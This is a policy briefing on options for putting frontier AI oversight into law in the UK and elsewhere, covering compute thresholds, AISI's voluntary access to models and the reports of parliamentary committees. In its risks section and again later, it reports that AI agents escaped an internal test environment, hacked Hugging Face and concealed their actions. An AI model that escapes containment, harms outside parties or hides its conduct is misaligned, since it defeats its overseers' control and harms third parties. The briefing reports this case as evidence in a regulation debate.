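# Should frontier AI regulation be put into law? Options for overseeing advanced models in the United Kingdom and elsewhere

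## Frontier models and the ways governments can oversee them

Frontier AI regulation means the rules, binding or voluntary, that governments apply to companies building the most capable AI models. Governments began debating such rules in earnest in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, and have since taken different approaches. The European Union has binding duties, several US states require companies to publish safety information, and Japan has a statute that carries no penalties. The United Kingdom has an internationally recognised public testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but AISI has no regulatory powers and the country has no frontier AI statute. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 election manifesto, but the government had still not introduced it by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

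### What a frontier model is and who builds one

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and operating a computer. As more capable models appear, a model can leave the frontier without changing. This makes the term awkward to use in law, so many drafters use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a proxy for capability.

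Few companies can afford to develop a leading AI system from scratch, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The main American developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google DeepMind is based in London but has belonged to Google since 2014. The leading Chinese developers include the companies behind the DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM models. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) notes that firms in these two countries develop most of the advanced models and are outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law on frontier AI would therefore mostly concern foreign companies.

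### The stages of a model's life

A developer (the company that trains a model) starts by collecting and cleaning vast amounts of text, images and other data. It then pre-trains the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, it adds tools, filters and an interface to make a usable product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access.

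Many models are deployed internally, meaning that the developer uses them inside the company before or without releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models this way to automate AI research. Outsiders see little of this use. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A year later, Charnock and colleagues cited rules in California, New York and the EU that call for private periodic reports, so the gap in governance has narrowed.

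Frontier AI rules still have gaps in how they cover models used inside the companies that develop them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces these gaps to an assumption inherited from product law, that a product is harmless until somebody buys it. That assumption works for a toaster, which a regulator can leave alone until it reaches the shop. Some frontier rules leave it unclear whether they cover internal systems. Others check a model at a fixed moment, although an internal model may change continually because no customer needs a stable version. Regulators also get few warning signs from a model that the public has not used.

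Developers usually release a model by running it on their own servers and selling access to it. Other organisations, called deployers, build it into their products. A bank, for example, might base a customer service assistant on another company's model. The developer can still monitor use, change safeguards or withdraw the model, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights. Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it. Chinese developers are producing a growing number of these models, according to the Commons committee. A November 2025 update in the same series as the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A law that requires a safeguard only on closed models may therefore delay access to similar models without it by only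 months.

### Risks from models and harms from uses

Frontier AI rules target a short list of severe harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compares nine sets of rules and proposals. All the US state bills in the comparison cover cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and serious crimes that an AI system commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control. The current bills set a high threshold for catastrophe, at more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or more than $1 billion in damage.

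The evidence is firmest for cyber risk. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, and the White House briefly explored government review of such models before release. The same skill also helps defenders. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's written statement to Parliament in October, reports that two British pilot schemes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.

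There is less evidence about biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. That result falls well short of showing that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues think it is still hard to tell how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds people back.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside its operator's instructions and the operator cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control, and judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. Rough recounts how, in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation, reached the internet, hacked the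 machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. On these facts the episode does not meet the strict definition, but it shows that a model can harm an outside company during its developer's internal tests.

*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a legislative hearing, distinguishes frontier models from automated decision systems, which are relatively simple tools that make predictions for one narrow purpose. If one of these tools, such as an employer's screening software, unfairly rejects applicants, the harm happens at a known place, to identifiable people, in an area where discrimination law already applies. Britain has built its whole approach on cases like this. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how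 British governments told existing regulators to deal with AI at the point of use, with a light touch, and left the development of frontier models alone.

A financial regulator can examine a bank's chatbot, but no sector regulator is responsible for the underlying model, which hospitals, schools and hackers also use. Sector regulators also have no natural role before someone deploys the model. Frontier regulation is meant to fill these gaps, but it would do very little for a job applicant rejected by an AI system. A country can reasonably want both frontier and sector regulation, and the EU AI Act contains both.

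### The options, from weakest to strongest

Governments have seven main ways to oversee a developer before harm occurs:

1. Voluntary commitments: companies promise to behave in certain ways, and nobody can enforce the promise.
2. A statute without penalties: the law sets out principles and calls for cooperation, with no sanction for refusing.
3. Duties to disclose: a developer must publish or file information, above all its safety framework, the document stating which risks it tests for, what results would worry it and what it would then do.
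4. Compulsory testing: a developer must let a public body or an independent evaluator examine the model.
5. Binding risk-management duties: a developer must assess and reduce risks to a standard that a regulator can enforce, as the EU AI Act requires for the most powerful models.
6. Licensing: an activity is forbidden until a public authority has approved it, and China's approval rules for public AI services are the nearest existing example.
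7. Powers to halt a model: an authority can order a developer to stop releasing, running or training it.

Liability differs from other forms of oversight because it applies after harm has occurred. People who have suffered a loss can sue the developer for compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care beforehand.

The ranking is rough. A licensing authority that approves every application constrains nobody, and compulsory testing gives the state information it cannot act on without some other power. Licensing puts the burden on the developer, which must satisfy the authority before it can proceed, whereas under a halting power the developer can proceed unless the authority notices the danger in time and steps in.

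Legislatures have so far preferred lighter forms of oversight. California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill with a provision for shutting models down, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. California and New York later passed laws centred on disclosure, after removing compulsory outside evaluation from the drafts; Illinois kept it. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) also lists well-structured disclosure among the improvements possible in the near term. All this is good evidence of what companies and politicians will accept, but much weaker evidence of which measures reduce risk.

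### Japan's statute without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The law firm alert White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* describes it as a law of basic policies and principles, with no monetary penalties. Article 7, in the English text of Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), places two duties on businesses that develop or use AI. They are to "endeavor" to use the technology actively, so as to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. These duties involve safety only through the government measures.

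Those measures include guidelines, which Article 13 directs the government to write in line with international norms. Under Article 16, officials study cases in which misuse of AI infringed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. A headquarters chaired by the prime minister may ask companies for help, but the Act provides no sanction if they decline. The Act covers any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference or judgement, and doesn't single out frontier models. It also includes a request that ordinary citizens deepen their understanding of AI.

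This was a deliberate choice, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* links to low AI adoption and investment in Japan and to the government's ambition to make the country the world's "most AI-friendly". Under the Act, the government approved a set of guidelines and a national plan in December 2025. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also publicly name a business that violates its obligations. This is an interpretation, because Article 16 mentions only guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". Bad publicity might persuade a company with many Japanese customers to comply, but for a foreign developer that cared little about those customers, the Act would differ little from a voluntary code.

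### What a law adds, and what it may lose

Most AI risk management is still voluntary, and companies continue to make new commitments. In October 2026 the White House and leading companies issued a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but warned that it left questions unanswered. In December several companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland.

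First, a law can compel developers to cooperate. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to models before release, and that AISI was now testing new ones, including Gemini 4 Argon. The voluntary system therefore does provide access, but ministers had to work to keep it. The Commons committee pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee access, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. A statute could require all of these, and penalties would give companies a reason to comply when compliance is expensive.

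A law also imposes the same duties on all competing developers within its reach, while promises bind only the companies that make them. The Dumfries House signatories named in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* are all American. Under a voluntary system, a developer that delays a release to repair a safeguard loses ground to a competitor that made no such promise.

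Voluntary oversight also raises a concern about accountability. The committee argued that a government answerable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Under a voluntary system, officials and companies can settle much of this in private, and MPs have no text to amend or vote on. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, one speaker complained that waiting had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

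The first argument against putting regulation into law is that AI develops quickly. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Their review, published in February 2026, reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Mythos arrived two months later, and a statute based on the February assessment would have been out of date by the summer.

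A law could also make companies less willing to cooperate. A company may show a testing body things that it would keep from an enforcer with the power to fine it. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December 2026, telling the BBC that a UK law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he reasons that this could happen because frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. This is a prediction about how companies would respond, and Britain can lose access without passing any law, as happened in June 2026, when the US government blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and another model, Fable.

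### Acts, regulations and codes of practice

"Putting rules into law" can mean several things in Britain, and much of the dispute is over which one to choose. Primary legislation is an Act of Parliament. Both Houses debate it and can amend it line by line, which makes it slow to pass and change. Secondary legislation consists of more detailed regulations that ministers make under powers an Act gives them. It is quicker, but Parliament can usually only accept or reject it as a whole. A code of practice is more detailed still and explains how to meet a legal duty. A company that departs from it may have to show that it met the duty another way. The EU uses a code to explain what its AI Act requires of developers of general-purpose models.

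A frontier law could combine an Act, regulations and a code. The Act might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, regulations might set the amount of training compute at which the duty begins, and a code might describe how to test competently. Ministers could then change the compute figure without asking Parliament for a new Act. Ritchie and colleagues want this kind of flexibility and propose a regulator that works from broad principles.

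When a law leaves AI rules to ministers, they may not make any, or their powers may be too broad. Recent British examples illustrate both risks. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not yet used the power. Until they do, companies have no new rules to follow under it. The same month, the government proposed an amendment on AI-related incidents to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the amendment left later steps to secondary legislation and consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

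Smith's objection matters even to people who want a strong law, since accountability to Parliament is one of their reasons for wanting it. Every decision an Act hands to ministers weakens that reason a little. Compute thresholds and test methods go out of date quickly, so they probably belong in regulations or codes. The case for delegation is much weaker for decisions about who can stop a model, on what grounds, and how large a fine can be.

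## How the United Kingdom came to rely on voluntary oversight

The United Kingdom relies on voluntary oversight because two governments did not pass AI legislation. The Conservatives decided against new AI law in 2023, and Labour promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but never introduced a bill.

### The white paper and the testing institute

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper, a statement of intended policy, on AI regulation. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, with no new regulator or Act. The Commons science committee's 2024 report *Governance of AI* lists the principles: AI systems should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out how they work, their results should be fair, someone should be accountable for each system, and people should have a way to challenge its decisions and get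 redress.

The principles had no legal force of their own. A financial regulator worried about unfair automated lending, for example, could use only its existing powers over lenders. The government said in the white paper that Parliament might later require regulators to take the principles into account, but peers were still asking for that duty in June 2026.

Sunak dealt with frontier developers separately. In November 2023 he hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. He launched AISI the same month, and Rough describes it as the first state-sponsored body in the world to focus on advanced AI safety. AISI could examine frontier models, but no law required developers to provide them.

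Some parliamentarians thought even the principles needed a statute. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill on AI in 2023, though few such bills become law without government support. It would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic risks, according to Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*. It also sets out core principles close to those in the white paper, with inclusion added. Holmes cites Ada Lovelace Institute research from 2025 in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. But people can favour a regulator without having any view on what powers it should have over frontier developers, and Holmes's bill is mainly about coordinating regulators rather than deciding those powers.

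### Labour's promise and its delay

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws ministers plan to introduce. A law limited to those companies would have left banks, hospitals and recruitment agencies under the white paper's arrangements.

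No bill appeared, and newspapers reported in early 2025 that ministers were delaying it to stay in step with Donald Trump's new administration. By that summer, ministers were planning a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament. Keir Starmer's government also planned to compel developers to submit models for testing before release, but those plans lapsed in 2026, the year he left office.

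A broader bill takes longer to write and is easier to oppose, and technology companies and the creative industries were already in a bitter dispute over copyright. In the Lords debate of June 2026, Lord Harper argued for quickly passing a fairly short Act that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles. According to Parallel Parliament, he cited the Online Safety Act as the example to avoid, with people "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

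Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AI policy. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister there, became minister of state for AI on 20 July, working jointly from the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes that he also attends Cabinet and calls the brief's new prominence encouraging. Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) reports that Burnham had to be persuaded to have a Cabinet minister for AI. The promised bill was no closer after these changes.

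Pressure for legislation grew after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or the government was considering statutory ones (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, wrote on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but gave no date for a decision.

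### What existing law covers

Ministers say AI is already regulated. Narayan's written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (14 January 2026) cites data protection, competition, equality and online safety law. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) adds product safety and employment law.

Data protection law limits what a company can do with personal information, and the Information Commissioner can fine companies that break it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces online platforms' duties to deal with illegal content. Like discrimination law, both sets of rules address familiar kinds of harm, whether a person or a machine causes them.

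This approach suits most AI but is a poor fit for the dangers that led Labour to make its promise. A developer could comply with all of these laws without ever testing whether its model can break into a hospital's computers or help someone make a pathogen. In April 2026 an MP or peer asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that regulators should deal with nearly all AI at the point of use, and that AISI was gathering evidence on the risks. But the question was about the few systems for which regulation at the point of use would come too late.

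Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is the nearest thing to a new AI safety power, but ministers had still not used it by October. According to Rough, it mainly concerns illegal AI-generated content, so its obvious target is a model that produces sexual images of children. The power looks like a weak basis for frontier rules because a model that finds software vulnerabilities, or an agent that escapes from its developer's test environment, causes harm without producing illegal content.

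Narayan made a much bolder claim for existing law at Labour's conference that autumn, saying that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass human abilities. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was "overstating the position". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owner. A developer can train lawfully on licensed material or its own.

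A bigger weakness of the claim is that copyright law concerns who owns the training data, and a model trained entirely on licensed data could be as dangerous as any other. Copyright law also does not readily reach training abroad, where most frontier training happens. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, and dropped that part of its case. Even if UK law did ban training, the ban would not affect a model trained abroad and sold in the UK.

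### The government's case for state capacity

Narayan made a much better argument on 8 July 2026, when Byrne's committee questioned him in the last days of the Starmer government (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He wanted Britain to be about the best place in the world at checking models for risk before deployment. He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to models before deployment because a statute required it, and that Britain was the only country outside the United States with that access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this to "state capacity", meaning specialists good enough that companies wanted to work with them. He argued that anyone proposing a different mechanism therefore had to show that it would deliver the same result.

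This is a serious argument, because AISI depends heavily on the goodwill of foreign companies. But Narayan's first fact, other countries' lack of success, is almost no evidence of whether a law would work, because few of them had tried to require access by law. He also told the MPs that putting the arrangement on a statutory footing "might be a helpful improvement" at some point.

The committee's Liberal Democrat member Charlie Maynard attacked the quality of AISI's access. He first claimed, wrongly, that AISI was not testing these models at all, but his later examples were better. He said AISI had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee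 more detail on what he called a "pretty full set of evaluations". Both accounts can be true, because AISI can test every important model and still run out of time if the developer decides when testing starts and when the product goes on sale. Narayan himself called Britain's ability to get access "very tenuous".

Maynard then asked, "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Narayan agreed. The minister added that Britain could not stop capable Chinese models either. Many are open-weight and beyond the reach of British law, so the country could not count on containing the danger and had to make itself harder to damage, through what he called "societal hardening". He is right that a statute would not recall a model that anyone can download, but that is no reason for Britain to have no power over a closed model that its developer sells to British customers and can still withdraw.

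Maynard also quoted *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government paper that AISI helped to write, which warned that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms without government intervention. Narayan replied that this was one scenario among several and a "pretty low-probability" one, though grave enough to take seriously. He proposed responding with a deeper understanding of the models, more investment in AI and a more resilient society. These measures would all be useful, but they would leave developers free to make their own decisions.

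By autumn the tone had changed. A government spokesperson, quoted by Business Quarter in September, said: "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". In the written statement of 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to judge how dangerous their own models are and keep the danger in check. That is close to the critics' own case. The measures that followed were mostly things the state would do for itself:

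- use frontier AI to strengthen more of its own computer systems
- plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm
- explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify developers' claims
- run its wider AI work through a taskforce under Lord Vallance that reports to the prime minister.

The October statement announced no frontier AI bill. The only legislation it mentioned was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before the Lords, which ministers were considering strengthening to deal with AI incidents. If ministers cannot rely solely on the companies, they need something else to rely on when a company declines to cooperate. The statement offered AISI's considerable expertise, but AISI needs the company's permission to apply it.

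### The human rights committee's call for an AI Bill

Two parliamentary committees recommended legislation, though they wanted different laws. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of six MPs and six peers, reported first, on 14 September 2026. It had begun its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights examined how AI already affects people. It heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and facial recognition in public places without consent. The committee concluded that the law was "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but nobody coordinates them, so some victims have no route to a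 remedy. People often do not know that an AI system was involved, which makes it hard to complain.

This conclusion damages the government's case because the white paper's approach was meant for exactly these situations, with an identifiable victim, a known deployer and existing rights, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found it failing there. The committee also examined whether regulators have the money and technical expertise to do the job. Existing laws may forbid a harm even when no one can detect it or prove who caused it.

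The committee traced part of the problem to developers, finding that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which are often smaller and less able to find faults. A council that buys a system, for example, can be held responsible for discrimination built into a model it could not inspect. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

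MPs and peers called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The bill would ban the most dangerous uses, regulate others according to risk and carry strong sanctions. The proposals also cover prior approval for high-risk activities, transparency and automated decisions. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* (Rijo, 2026) reports 20 recommendations in all, including due diligence duties for both developers and deployers and a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The government had two months to respond.

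This would be a much bigger law than the one Labour promised in 2024, and it would cover thousands of organisations that have never trained a model. It would cover frontier developers too, but a rule against emotion-reading software does not help with a model that escapes from its test environment. Ministers who wanted to legislate quickly on frontier models would have good reason to do so in a separate bill, even if they accepted everything the committee said.

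### *Guardrails for growth*

The second call came from Byrne's committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. On 13 October it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from AISI and senior officials. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term investigation the next day. Its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, followed on 18 November. Labour MPs hold seven of the committee's eleven seats, so ministers could not dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

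Its central complaint is that developers set their own risk thresholds and then judge whether their models meet them. A developer's safety framework might, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer decides what "substantial" means, designs the test, interprets the result and chooses the safeguard. AISI may run its own tests and reach a different conclusion, but the developer is free to release the model anyway.

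The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk.
2. The state has no statutory power to get access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment before release are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
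6. Developers do not have to report incidents.
7. No authority can restrict or halt a deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm lack adequate ways to establish liability and get redress.
10. Whistleblowers lack sufficient protection.

The first gap is the hardest to fill. Parliament could require incident reporting without settling any deep question about risk. But if it told a regulator to halt unacceptably dangerous models, it would have to give some idea of what is unacceptable, and the science of measuring these dangers is immature. Developers can fairly say that they know their own models best and that a numerical threshold set by the government might be arbitrary. That is a good reason to involve them in setting thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let a company with a product to sell make the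 final decision.

The gaps also depend on one another. Access to models is of limited use to officials who cannot halt deployment, and without access they would not know when to halt it. A government that picked only the two or three easiest items from this list could end up with a law that looks substantial but changes few decisions.

To close the gaps, the committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill. It thought more than one kind of law would be needed, and set out five approaches that may all be necessary. Targeted rules would deal with known risks, while a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm would cover unforeseen ones. A digital rights framework would give individuals protections and remedies, including some of what the human rights committee wanted. New offences would criminalise the misuse of models. The fifth approach is international cooperation, including a convention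 on AI safety.

These measures would address different problems, and some would do little to reduce frontier risk. A criminal offence may deter a fraudster from using a model to rob pensioners, but it deters nobody when an AI agent does something no one instructed it to do. Targeted rules, such as a requirement to file a report, are easier to enforce than a general duty because compliance is easier to check, but they go out of date as models change. The committee recognised that each approach has limits on its own, and asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. That request may be the easiest for ministers to meet and the most useful in the short term, since they would have to say which gaps they accept.

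The committee presented all this as a way to get more out of AI. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt a technology they do not trust, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. Narayan made a similar point to the human rights committee early in 2026, saying in evidence published by UK Parliament that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people adopted it with trust. The minister and the MPs agree that adoption depends on trust, but disagree about whether people can trust a system whose safety depends on the cooperation of the companies it is supposed to check.

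### The position in December 2026

Burnham has so far responded by seeking international action. In his first conference speech as Labour leader, he promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to put AI "centre stage", followed by a new global code. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, where Commons committee chairs question the prime minister. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he said nations must urgently unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems.

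He did so while confirming that a cyber attack, probably carried out with AI tools, had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. He set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. "Principles are not laws," Khan objected. Britain had already set out five principles in 2023, but it gave those to regulators that had some powers to apply them.

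Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, settled the immediate question on 6 December, when he told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, calling it counter-productive, and repeated his warning about losing access to the best models. He thus rejected one obvious way to enforce independent verification, which was one of the prime minister's principles. Days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm, as Constantin recounts.

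Reynolds's position is also hard to reconcile with the government's own clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which includes the wide inspection and testing powers that Smith criticised. If any British legal power over developers puts access at risk, this one should too. If ministers believe they can take such a power without risking access, they need to explain why a testing duty would be different.

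Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, whoever makes it. Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so the formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due in mid-January 2027.

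## Which models and companies a law would cover

Labour's 2024 promise to regulate a "handful of companies" is too vague for a court to apply. A statute has to let a company work out whether it has duties, ideally before it starts training a model. It also has to keep working when the leading companies change.

Legislators can choose among five tests: the computation used in training, the size of the company, what the model can do, how many people use it, and a regulator's decision. Most existing laws start with computation and add another test.

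### Counting the computation

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are, in effect, the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the weights, or about six in total. Training a model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (20 trillion) therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of California's 10^26.

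Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those go into the formula. V3, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU figure, excluding the extra training that produced R1.

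The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers choose how much compute to use when they plan a model, so they know early whether the law applies. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, S.B. 53, published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" includes a company that has only started training a model, if it "intends to use" enough computing power.

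However, developers count the operations used in training themselves, and outsiders have trouble checking the count. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that the initial training of each of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov concluded that several of the Opus models were probably below that figure, and revised earlier assumptions about the chips, the number format and the amount of data. If a well-informed outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator needs access to the developer's records.

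The law also has to define which computation counts toward the threshold. California includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into stages. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also mentions generating synthetic data (text that one model writes to train another). California's definition does not mention this, so a company close to the threshold could argue that computation used to generate such data does not count.

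### The thresholds in law

| Law | Test for the model | Test for the company | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California, S.B. 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature |
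| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, with further conditions | None for the safety duties | The government, by presidential decree |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the strictest duties formally depend on a model's capability. They apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model is an exception. A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, helps to identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties on documentation and copyright.

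New York's law now uses the same figures as California's, but it began with a different test. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses revenue instead. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, while California's law has applied since January 2026.

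South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It promotes the AI industry and regulates high-impact uses such as medical devices and lending, as well as frontier systems. Article 32 requires operators of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to set up a way to respond to safety incidents. The Act leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 and applies the duties only to systems that also meet conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

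A threshold of 10^26 operations covers far fewer models than one of 10^25. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds, according to CSIS. On those estimates, the EU's strictest duties would apply to about eighteen models, while California's law would apply to three models from two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

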